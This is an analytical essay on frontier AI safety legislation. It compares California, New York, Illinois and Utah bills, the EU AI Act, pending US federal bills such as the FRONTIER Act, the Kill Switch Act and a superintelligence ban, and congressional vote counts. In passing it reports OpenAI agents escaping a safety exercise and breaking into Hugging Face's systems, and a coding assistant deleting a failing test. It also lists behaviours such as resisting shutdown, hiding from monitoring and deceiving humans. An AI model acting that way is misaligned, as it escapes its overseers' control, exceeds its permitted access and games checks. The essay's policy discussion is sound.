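The remaining text was still close to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and banned them from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could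 ask for a court order.

The June text also treated a distilled model as a frontier model in its own right if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. None of the three current state laws has such a clause, which would have closed one of the larger gaps in their thresholds.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign the bill. When the legislature is out of session, a New York governor has 30 days to act on a bill after requesting it, and a bill still unsigned at the end of the year dies (a pocket veto). IAPP noted that Hochul used nearly all the time available. The delay helped her bargain with the sponsors, because she could kill their bill by leaving it unsigned.

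Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the June bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, a common arrangement in New York. The rewrite, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

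| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
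| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order against a violation | Yes | Not provided | Yes | Not provided |

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office in the Department of Financial Services and higher fines for repeat violations than California's. The rewrite also widened the law in places, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50 and adding California's reports on risks from internal use. Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, in a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Uniformity helps companies that would otherwise have to comply with two different laws, but New York achieved it almost entirely by moving towards California's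 weaker law.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators modeled SB 315 on the California and New York laws and added a yearly independent audit. Advocates had pushed for audits in both of those states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Even with the audit requirement, SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

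TechNet opposed the audit in committee. According to WTOP, its representative said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certification. This is a reasonable worry about a profession that barely exists, and it may be one reason to welcome the audits' late start in 2028. The objection had little influence on legislators, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

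OpenAI wanted a federal law, but told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could together set a "de facto national direction of travel", a strategy it has called "reverse federalism". Legislators estimated that the three states hold about 20% of the US population but about 40% of its AI market. By the time Illinois voted, the companies already had to comply with nearly the same rules elsewhere, so the extra cost of a third law was mostly the audit.

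Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, called it a huge step forward. The audit does not cover whether a model is ready for release, and he would like outsiders to judge that next.

### Utah's HB 286

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tried something similar with HB 286, which used California's compute and revenue thresholds. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Unlike California's law, it also required a child protection plan for chatbots that many minors might use.

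Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Calling HB 286 "unfixable" ruled out the kind of bargain that Wiener and the New York sponsors had made. The bill had no ban on releases, no shutdown duty and no yearly audit for Fiefia to trade away. Trump's administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all, so a softer bill would not have met its objection. A Republican legislature also had good reason to listen to a Republican White House, which Newsom and Hochul, as Democrats, could ignore.

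Sponsoring the bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will join the Senate, where his bill died. One primary is weak evidence of what voters think of frontier AI rules, but the result may encourage other Republican sponsors.

### How Europe adopted its rules

For most EU laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, must then agree on the same final version. Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a law on population grounds, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population must oppose it.

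The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a version that required developers of all "foundation models", a broad term for general-purpose models, to assess and reduce risks.

In November 2023, as negotiators were trying to finish the Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. They feared the rules would hurt European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over the issue. The three countries together have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

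Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session that lasted most of three days. It set fairly light documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models and applied the demanding safety duties only to models with systemic risk. Codes of practice remained as a voluntary way to show compliance with binding rules. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it that May.

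Bargaining in Europe narrowed the duties but left the Commission with enforcement powers, including fines and the power to withdraw a model. One likely reason is that the rules on general-purpose models were one chapter in a much larger law. Governments that disliked the chapter could have stopped it only by rejecting the whole law, after nearly three years of work and just before a European election. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors of the RAISE Act had a larger bill to put their proposals in.

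### The bill Britain has not passed

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning a large majority, it repeated the aim in July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, but did not name a bill. Ministers postponed the legislation in 2025, partly because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and the promise has still not become law.

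This delay happened because British ministers had other priorities and never put a bill to a vote, not because they needed a supermajority. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it really wants, and the House of Lords can normally only hold it up. Ministers have so far faced few political consequences for promising to legislate on frontier AI and then postponing it.

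### What survived, and whether it was worth it

The American bargains were much the same. Every law kept requirements for published safety plans and incident reports. Damages, bans on risky releases and the shutdown duty were dropped, and penalties were reduced. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after SB 1047 moved away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

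Disclosure did so well because companies already produced most of the documents. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and the findings in New York's amendment state the same about the major developers. Under a ban on unreasonable risk, by contrast, a court might disagree with the company about what was reasonable after the harm was done, with a great deal of money at stake.

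On a generous reading, the concessions made it possible to pass laws that would otherwise have failed. Newsom had vetoed the strong version, and Hochul could have let her state's bill lapse. A modest statute gives a state reporting channels, officials who learn the subject, and a text that legislators can amend. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings, another think tank, says the hope behind SB 53 is to build an information base for later policy.

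The harsher reading is that the concessions removed the part that would matter in an emergency. Suppose a company finds that its new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, but releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch something similar. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made that release illegal if the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. Under the present state laws, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it complies with those laws if its framework allowed the release and its statements were honest.

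Which reading is more convincing depends on what one thinks the main danger is. The laws deal with a good part of it if it is secrecy, but if it is that companies will knowingly take risks under competitive pressure, the laws mostly ensure a record of those risks.

Judging by the votes, some concessions seem to have done more than others to get the laws passed. Removing the release ban and the liability provisions probably secured the governors' signatures, although nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a middle version. The case for dropping audits from SB 53 looks weaker in hindsight, since Illinois passed a stricter audit rule the next year with no votes against it in the House. By then, however, models were more capable, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the rule. Legislators elsewhere who want an audit requirement can still cite Illinois as a precedent. No state has revived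 the release ban, the shutdown duty or the claim for damages.

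## What would the stricter bills in Congress do?

Members of Congress have revived all three of those ideas, with the claim for damages in its narrowest form. Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other bills would restrict developers directly. The four below have a published text or a detailed summary, and none of them has become law.

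| Bill and sponsors | What triggers it | Main duty | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Follow a safety framework, accept audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; for defying an order, up to $10 million a day, and prison if willful |
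| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Training compute | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Compute worth over $100 million, and $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep the ability to shut a system down, report incidents, obey orders | Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
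| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, or one "precursor" trait | Do not develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

### The FRONTIER Act: verifiers and emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would impose much the same duties as the state laws, including a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration. But a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would also set minimum requirements for the framework, so a lax one would no longer comply.

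Most of these duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells very little, but a laboratory with no sales would still be exempt from most of the act.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier must judge whether the company's framework and other precautions are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. The precautions pass if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

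That test is more permissive than it sounds. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass a simple comparison with expected benefits of $50 billion. A regulator could instruct verifiers to give disasters extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

The verifier reports at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough. A verifier can lose its licence if models it assessed turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had found the weakness and the company ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict. But the bill lists no penalty for a company that rejects the advice, and it leaves the question of when a correction is mandatory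 to regulations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The incident-reporting rules are broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. Losing control of a model is enough to require a report. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours, provided the model involved was above the compute threshold.

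The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Development includes training, so the secretary could stop a training run. None of the three state laws expressly gives an official that power.

An order would work like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
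2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the company asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30, only five days remain to issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

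A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would normally stay in force during the challenge. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's output, so the company couldn't evade it by distilling the model into a new one. Defying an order for 45 days could cost $450 million in fines, which a very large developer might be able to afford. Its executives would probably worry more about the prison sentence of up to 10 years that a willful violation could bring.

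The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Taken literally, these definitions would let the secretary act whenever such a chance already exists, even if no disaster is close. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", as Fathom seems to.

The same section would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Companies that complain of informal pressure from the White House would get a written order, a deadline and review by a judge.

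### Testing before release

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would give the energy secretary 90 days from enactment to set up a programme that tests the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies would have to take part, and those that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A year of noncompliance would therefore cost a company at least $365 million. The House bills set only maximum fines, which an official or judge can reduce to almost nothing.

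The bill is much less definite about what should follow a bad test result. The secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on what the tests found. This order makes sense if dangerous models are several years away, but if they are closer, Congress would receive the recommendations at about the time it needed rules in place.

Senate Democrats have also proposed an AI Safety Board that would get access to models 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary framework. The extra two weeks would help testers, but what the board can do after a test matters more. A board that can only write a report may embarrass a company into delaying a release, but couldn't require the delay.

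A third group of senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a more general safety bill in September 2026, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and would let the commerce secretary ask for proof.

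The duty in the senators' proposal would let an official demand evidence before anything went wrong, unlike the duty of reasonable care in California's SB 1047. A duty of care stays up to date because what counts as reasonable rises as safety methods improve. But a company cannot be sure what the duty requires until an official or a court decides. The senators would also still have to choose what happens when a company's evidence is weak.

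### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. It would cover only companies that offer others, as a service, a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of compute at cloud prices, and that earn at least $500 million a year from that system. A laboratory that has not yet sold anything would be exempt.

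The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds occur when a system, even without causing harm, resists a lawful shutdown, hides a capability or action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

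The clause about unintended goals is so broad that it arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a deleted test is unlikely to lead to a national shutdown, but the company might have to report it within 15 days.

The bill is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have happened before the secretary can act. Incidents such as concealment or resistance to shutdown would often come before serious damage, so the secretary might still act in time. But there would be no such warning from a model that behaved perfectly until it helped someone release a pathogen.

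Another difficulty is that the bill exempts incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might include the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety exercise, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts, so OpenAI could argue that they were still in a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's computers. That seems the better argument, but a clearer exemption would avoid this dispute in an emergency.

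A company could appeal to the secretary within 48 hours and later to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force during the appeals. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so investigators could study them. If it ignored the order for 30 days, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The bill doesn't mention stopping training, and a kill switch would do little about a model whose weights had already been published.

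### From a ban on self-improvement to a ban on superintelligence

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, until federal safeguards were in place. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. An engineer who could be prosecuted has a stronger reason to refuse an order than one whose employer could be fined. The bill would treat deploying a model that destroys a civilian population as a crime against humanity.

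Khanna also cosponsors the strictest bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. According to their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet department had rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would then monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

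After the pause, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). No other published bill would create a true licensing system like this one.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them, so even a very rich company couldn't treat the penalty as a business expense.

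### What counts as superintelligence?

According to the sponsors' summary from early September, the bill would cover any system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The word "match" sets a low bar for superintelligence. According to BillTrack50, a 2025 Senate bill on military planning uses "match or exceed" to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually considered an earlier stage. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, and the company's president said the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If so, the summary's definition of superintelligence might have covered a product already on sale.

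When the sponsors unveiled the bill three weeks later, the definition applied only to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This is an improvement, but it doesn't specify which humans or tasks to use for comparison. A model can outperform nearly every programmer and still make mistakes a child would notice, so a prosecutor and the company's lawyers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by testing it on different tasks.

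A definition based on disempowering humanity addresses the actual danger, but nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system can overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests. The ban also covers development, when people can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do.

The Sanders and Casar bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system that shows even one of six warning signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the introduced text, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six: the ability to automate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, keep operating despite an attempted shutdown, help design weapons of mass destruction,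 deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

### Applying the ban to a current model

Anthropic develops, possesses and internally runs the Claude models it uses in its own research, and the ban covers each of these acts. A prosecutor would not need to prove that a model exceeds human ability, because one precursor trait is enough.

The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, AI would have added over 50% of the old pace. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason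 points out, "automate" has no such qualifier.

Anthropic could answer that automating many research tasks is different from automating the whole process, since people still choose goals and check results. That is a reasonable reading of the bill's text, but the sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which would not help Anthropic's defence.

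Even if Anthropic won that argument, the prosecutor could turn to the other traits. The same press release says current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and the Hugging Face incident is good evidence that at least OpenAI's can.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Executives who had read METR's estimate would find it hard to claim they didn't know of the risk. Investors might also be liable, since the ban covers funding.

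Reason is therefore right that the bill, as written, would probably outlaw some of today's leading models. Its article treats this as a flaw, but the sponsors seem to intend much of it. They cited what current models can do as grounds for the ban, and Sanders argued that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their products more advanced. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

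Those answers fit together only if companies can remove the banned traits and keep their models useful. That should be easy for a system that predicts protein shapes, but it would be very hard for a general model that writes software, because much AI research consists of writing software. Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a measurable limit, such as a cap on how much research a system can complete without people. It could also spare ordinary products by applying only to systems that have several precursor traits together, but the warning would then come later.

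### Who fills in the details?

Legislators can write a precise rule into the statute or delegate the details to an agency, which issues regulations with the force of law. A fixed rule is harder for a hostile administration to weaken, and companies know what it requires as soon as it passes. An agency can revise a regulation without waiting for Congress. Fathom favours delegation because AI changes faster than statutes do.

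The FRONTIER Act delegates a good deal to the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the rules for verifiers, after public comment, and would review the framework requirements every year. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, so this looks like a mistake worth correcting before the bill advances.

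Lieu and Moran's bill would let the homeland security secretary expand or narrow the range of companies and systems it covers, within 90 days and then every year. Its reach would therefore depend on the secretary's willingness to regulate, and could grow to include smaller dangerous models or shrink to almost nothing.

A bill that delegates to an agency also depends on the agency acting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire a verifier only after the under secretary has licensed one, so if the under secretary never does, the requirement never takes effect. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, by contrast, lasts until the new department has established its rules, so a president who refused to set up the department would prolong the pause. The president's prosecutors could decline to enforce it, but companies would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

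Blaze Media's *Bern notice* objects that a cabinet department that decides which systems may proceed would become politicised. This serious concern also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because the commerce secretary serves the president and has the final say on emergency orders. Obernolte and Trahan included the usual protections of written reasons, deadlines and court review, and they also require the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days.

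### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end seven years after enactment, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 2938*. Sunset clauses can win over legislators who fear making a permanent mistake, and they force a later Congress to look at whether the law worked.

Opponents could wait for the programme to expire, because a minority that could not repeal it might be able to block its renewal. Companies would also have less reason to invest in complying as the expiry date approached. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of both problems by putting the time limits on the emergency orders and leaving the law itself permanent. An official must keep justifying a restriction, but Congress does not have to keep renewing the power to impose one.

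Sanders also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from AI. The moratorium would stay in place if Congress deadlocked, whereas a restriction with a sunset clause would expire. The companies would therefore have to lobby for a safety law to get the moratorium lifted.

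## How many votes does a federal law need?

In the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027, Democrats can pass a frontier AI bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need four Republican senators to send it to Trump. If he vetoes it, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to reach the two thirds of each house required to override him.

Those numbers hold only if every Democrat votes for the same bill, and AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas a bill could include. They also leave out the stages where a bill can be stopped without a vote, as most of the AI bills of 2026 were.

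### Committees and the House floor

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text in a drafting session (a markup) and send it to the full chamber. It can also do nothing, and most bills never leave committee. The chair decides what the committee takes up, so an unwilling chair can usually stop a bill.

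AI falls under many House committees. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that ranged from research funding and classroom curricula to safety rules for the largest models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. They therefore split it into 11 bills by subject, and the Science Committee approved the ones it received in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee.

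Splitting the draft got parts of it through committee within weeks, but the hardest part then had to pass on its own. In Europe, the rules on general-purpose models had survived partly because they were one chapter of a much larger law.

None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, then a December vote on a package that recombined the bills. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November he was still saying House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress. The legislation would give a standards and testing centre in the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

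On 19 November his co-author, Trahan, released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over in committee. That gives Obernolte a strong reason to hurry, but Trahan has little reason to rush a compromise through the outgoing House because her party will run the next one.

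A bill that leaves committee still needs a place on the House schedule, which the majority's leaders control. They normally bring it up under a "rule", a resolution that sets the terms of debate, and the House adopts both the rule and the bill by simple majority. In September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had just told reporters that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and the House went into recess. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, believed that several AI bills already had enough support to pass. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If he was right, the election has removed that obstacle, because Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, is in line to become Speaker.

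### The dispute over a new committee

The election has not reduced the number of committees that claim jurisdiction over AI. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, proposed a select committee to consolidate their work. He withheld his endorsement in the race for Senate Democratic leader while he pressed both candidates for a plan. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, favoured a joint committee of both houses. Chuck Schumer, the incumbent, won on 1 December without stating his position.

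Lawmakers who would lose power to a new committee are less keen. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, told reporters he would "want to see the specifics", and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, as Lau and colleagues note.

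Hickenlooper is right that a bill is more likely to fail when it needs eight committee chairs to cooperate, but his proposed select committee might not fix this. Select committees often have no power to send bills to the floor, and one without that power would hold hearings while the same eight chairs kept control of the text. Congress would have to give the new committee authority over legislation, which the existing chairs want to keep.

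### The Senate and the president

In the Senate, a bill's opponents can filibuster it by keeping debate open indefinitely. Ending debate, called cloture, requires the votes of three fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 when there are no vacancies, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. After cloture, the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

If the two houses pass different texts, one must accept the other's version or they must negotiate a third, and each new version can face another filibuster. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it, in which case it fails by pocket veto.

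Democrats have won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Senate figure includes independents, such as Sanders, who sit with the party.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
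| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| House veto override | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Three House races were still open in early December. In Minnesota, the Democrat Jake Johnson led by 324 votes in a recount, with certification due on 8 December. Two Louisiana districts were due to hold runoffs on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Overriding a veto in the House would take 30 Republican votes if Johnson keeps his lead, or 28 if Democrats win all three seats.

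An override would be harder in the Senate than in the House. The eleven Republicans needed in the Senate are a quarter of the party's senators, while the 31 needed in the House are about 18% of its representatives. Absences could help a little, since an override takes two thirds of those voting, not of all members. If four Republican senators stayed away, 96 would vote and 64 would be enough, so Democrats would need only eight Republicans to vote with them. A Republican senator who didn't want to defy Trump openly could still help by missing the vote.

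### Why a majority may not be enough

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel offered a general account of this problem in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). His model places the president and every legislator on a line according to the policy each likes best. Each of them prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their own position. Whether a bill passes then depends on a few people at particular positions on the line.

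AI policies could be placed on a scale from 0, meaning no federal duties for developers, to 10, meaning a ban on all frontier development. If the 100 senators are ranked from strictest to most lenient, a bill to tighten the rules needs the 60th senator, because if that senator prefers existing policy, so do the 40 more lenient ones, and 41 senators can sustain a filibuster. If the president vetoes the bill, it also needs the 67th senator, whom Krehbiel calls the veto pivot. A bill to loosen the rules needs 60 votes counted from the lenient end, so it needs the 41st senator from the strict end.

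Suppose the president's ideal policy is 1, the 67th senator's is 3, the 60th senator's is 4, the middle senator's is 6 and the 41st senator's is 7. These positions are invented, but their order fits a lenient president facing a stricter Congress.

| Existing policy | What can pass | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A law just under 4 | The president vetoes anything stricter than 2. The 67th senator, at 3, will override only for a policy closer to 3 than 2 is. |
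| 5 | Nothing | The 67th senator upholds a veto of anything stricter. The 41st senator helps filibuster anything looser. |
| 9 | A law at 6 | The 41st senator, at 7, prefers 6 to 9, and the president is happy to sign. |

In the top row, the 60th senator would have accepted almost anything below 6, so without the veto the Senate could have come very close to what its middle member wanted, but the veto pulls the result down to just under 4. In the middle row, a majority also wants 6 but gets no change. Existing policies between 3 and 7, a range Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval, cannot change in either direction. An override also needs the House's votes, so in practice the more lenient of the two houses' veto pivots sets the limit.

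Federal law on frontier developers is now close to 0, so the model predicts that a mild law could pass, even over Trump's veto, if the 11th most willing Republican senator wants any binding rules. It also suggests that Democrats gain less from a 56-seat majority than they might hope. Winning more seats has moved the 60th senator much closer to them, but the 67th is still a Republican, one less strict than a quarter of the party.

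The model gives no special power to committee chairs or the Speaker, although they stopped the 2026 bills before most members could vote. It treats an override as an ordinary choice between two policies, but a Republican senator who votes to override also breaks publicly with Trump. And it places all members on a single line, although they disagree on at least two questions: how strict the federal rules should be and whether to preempt state law. A Republican might accept stronger federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws, but the same exchange might lose Democrats.

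### How the Senate talks stalled

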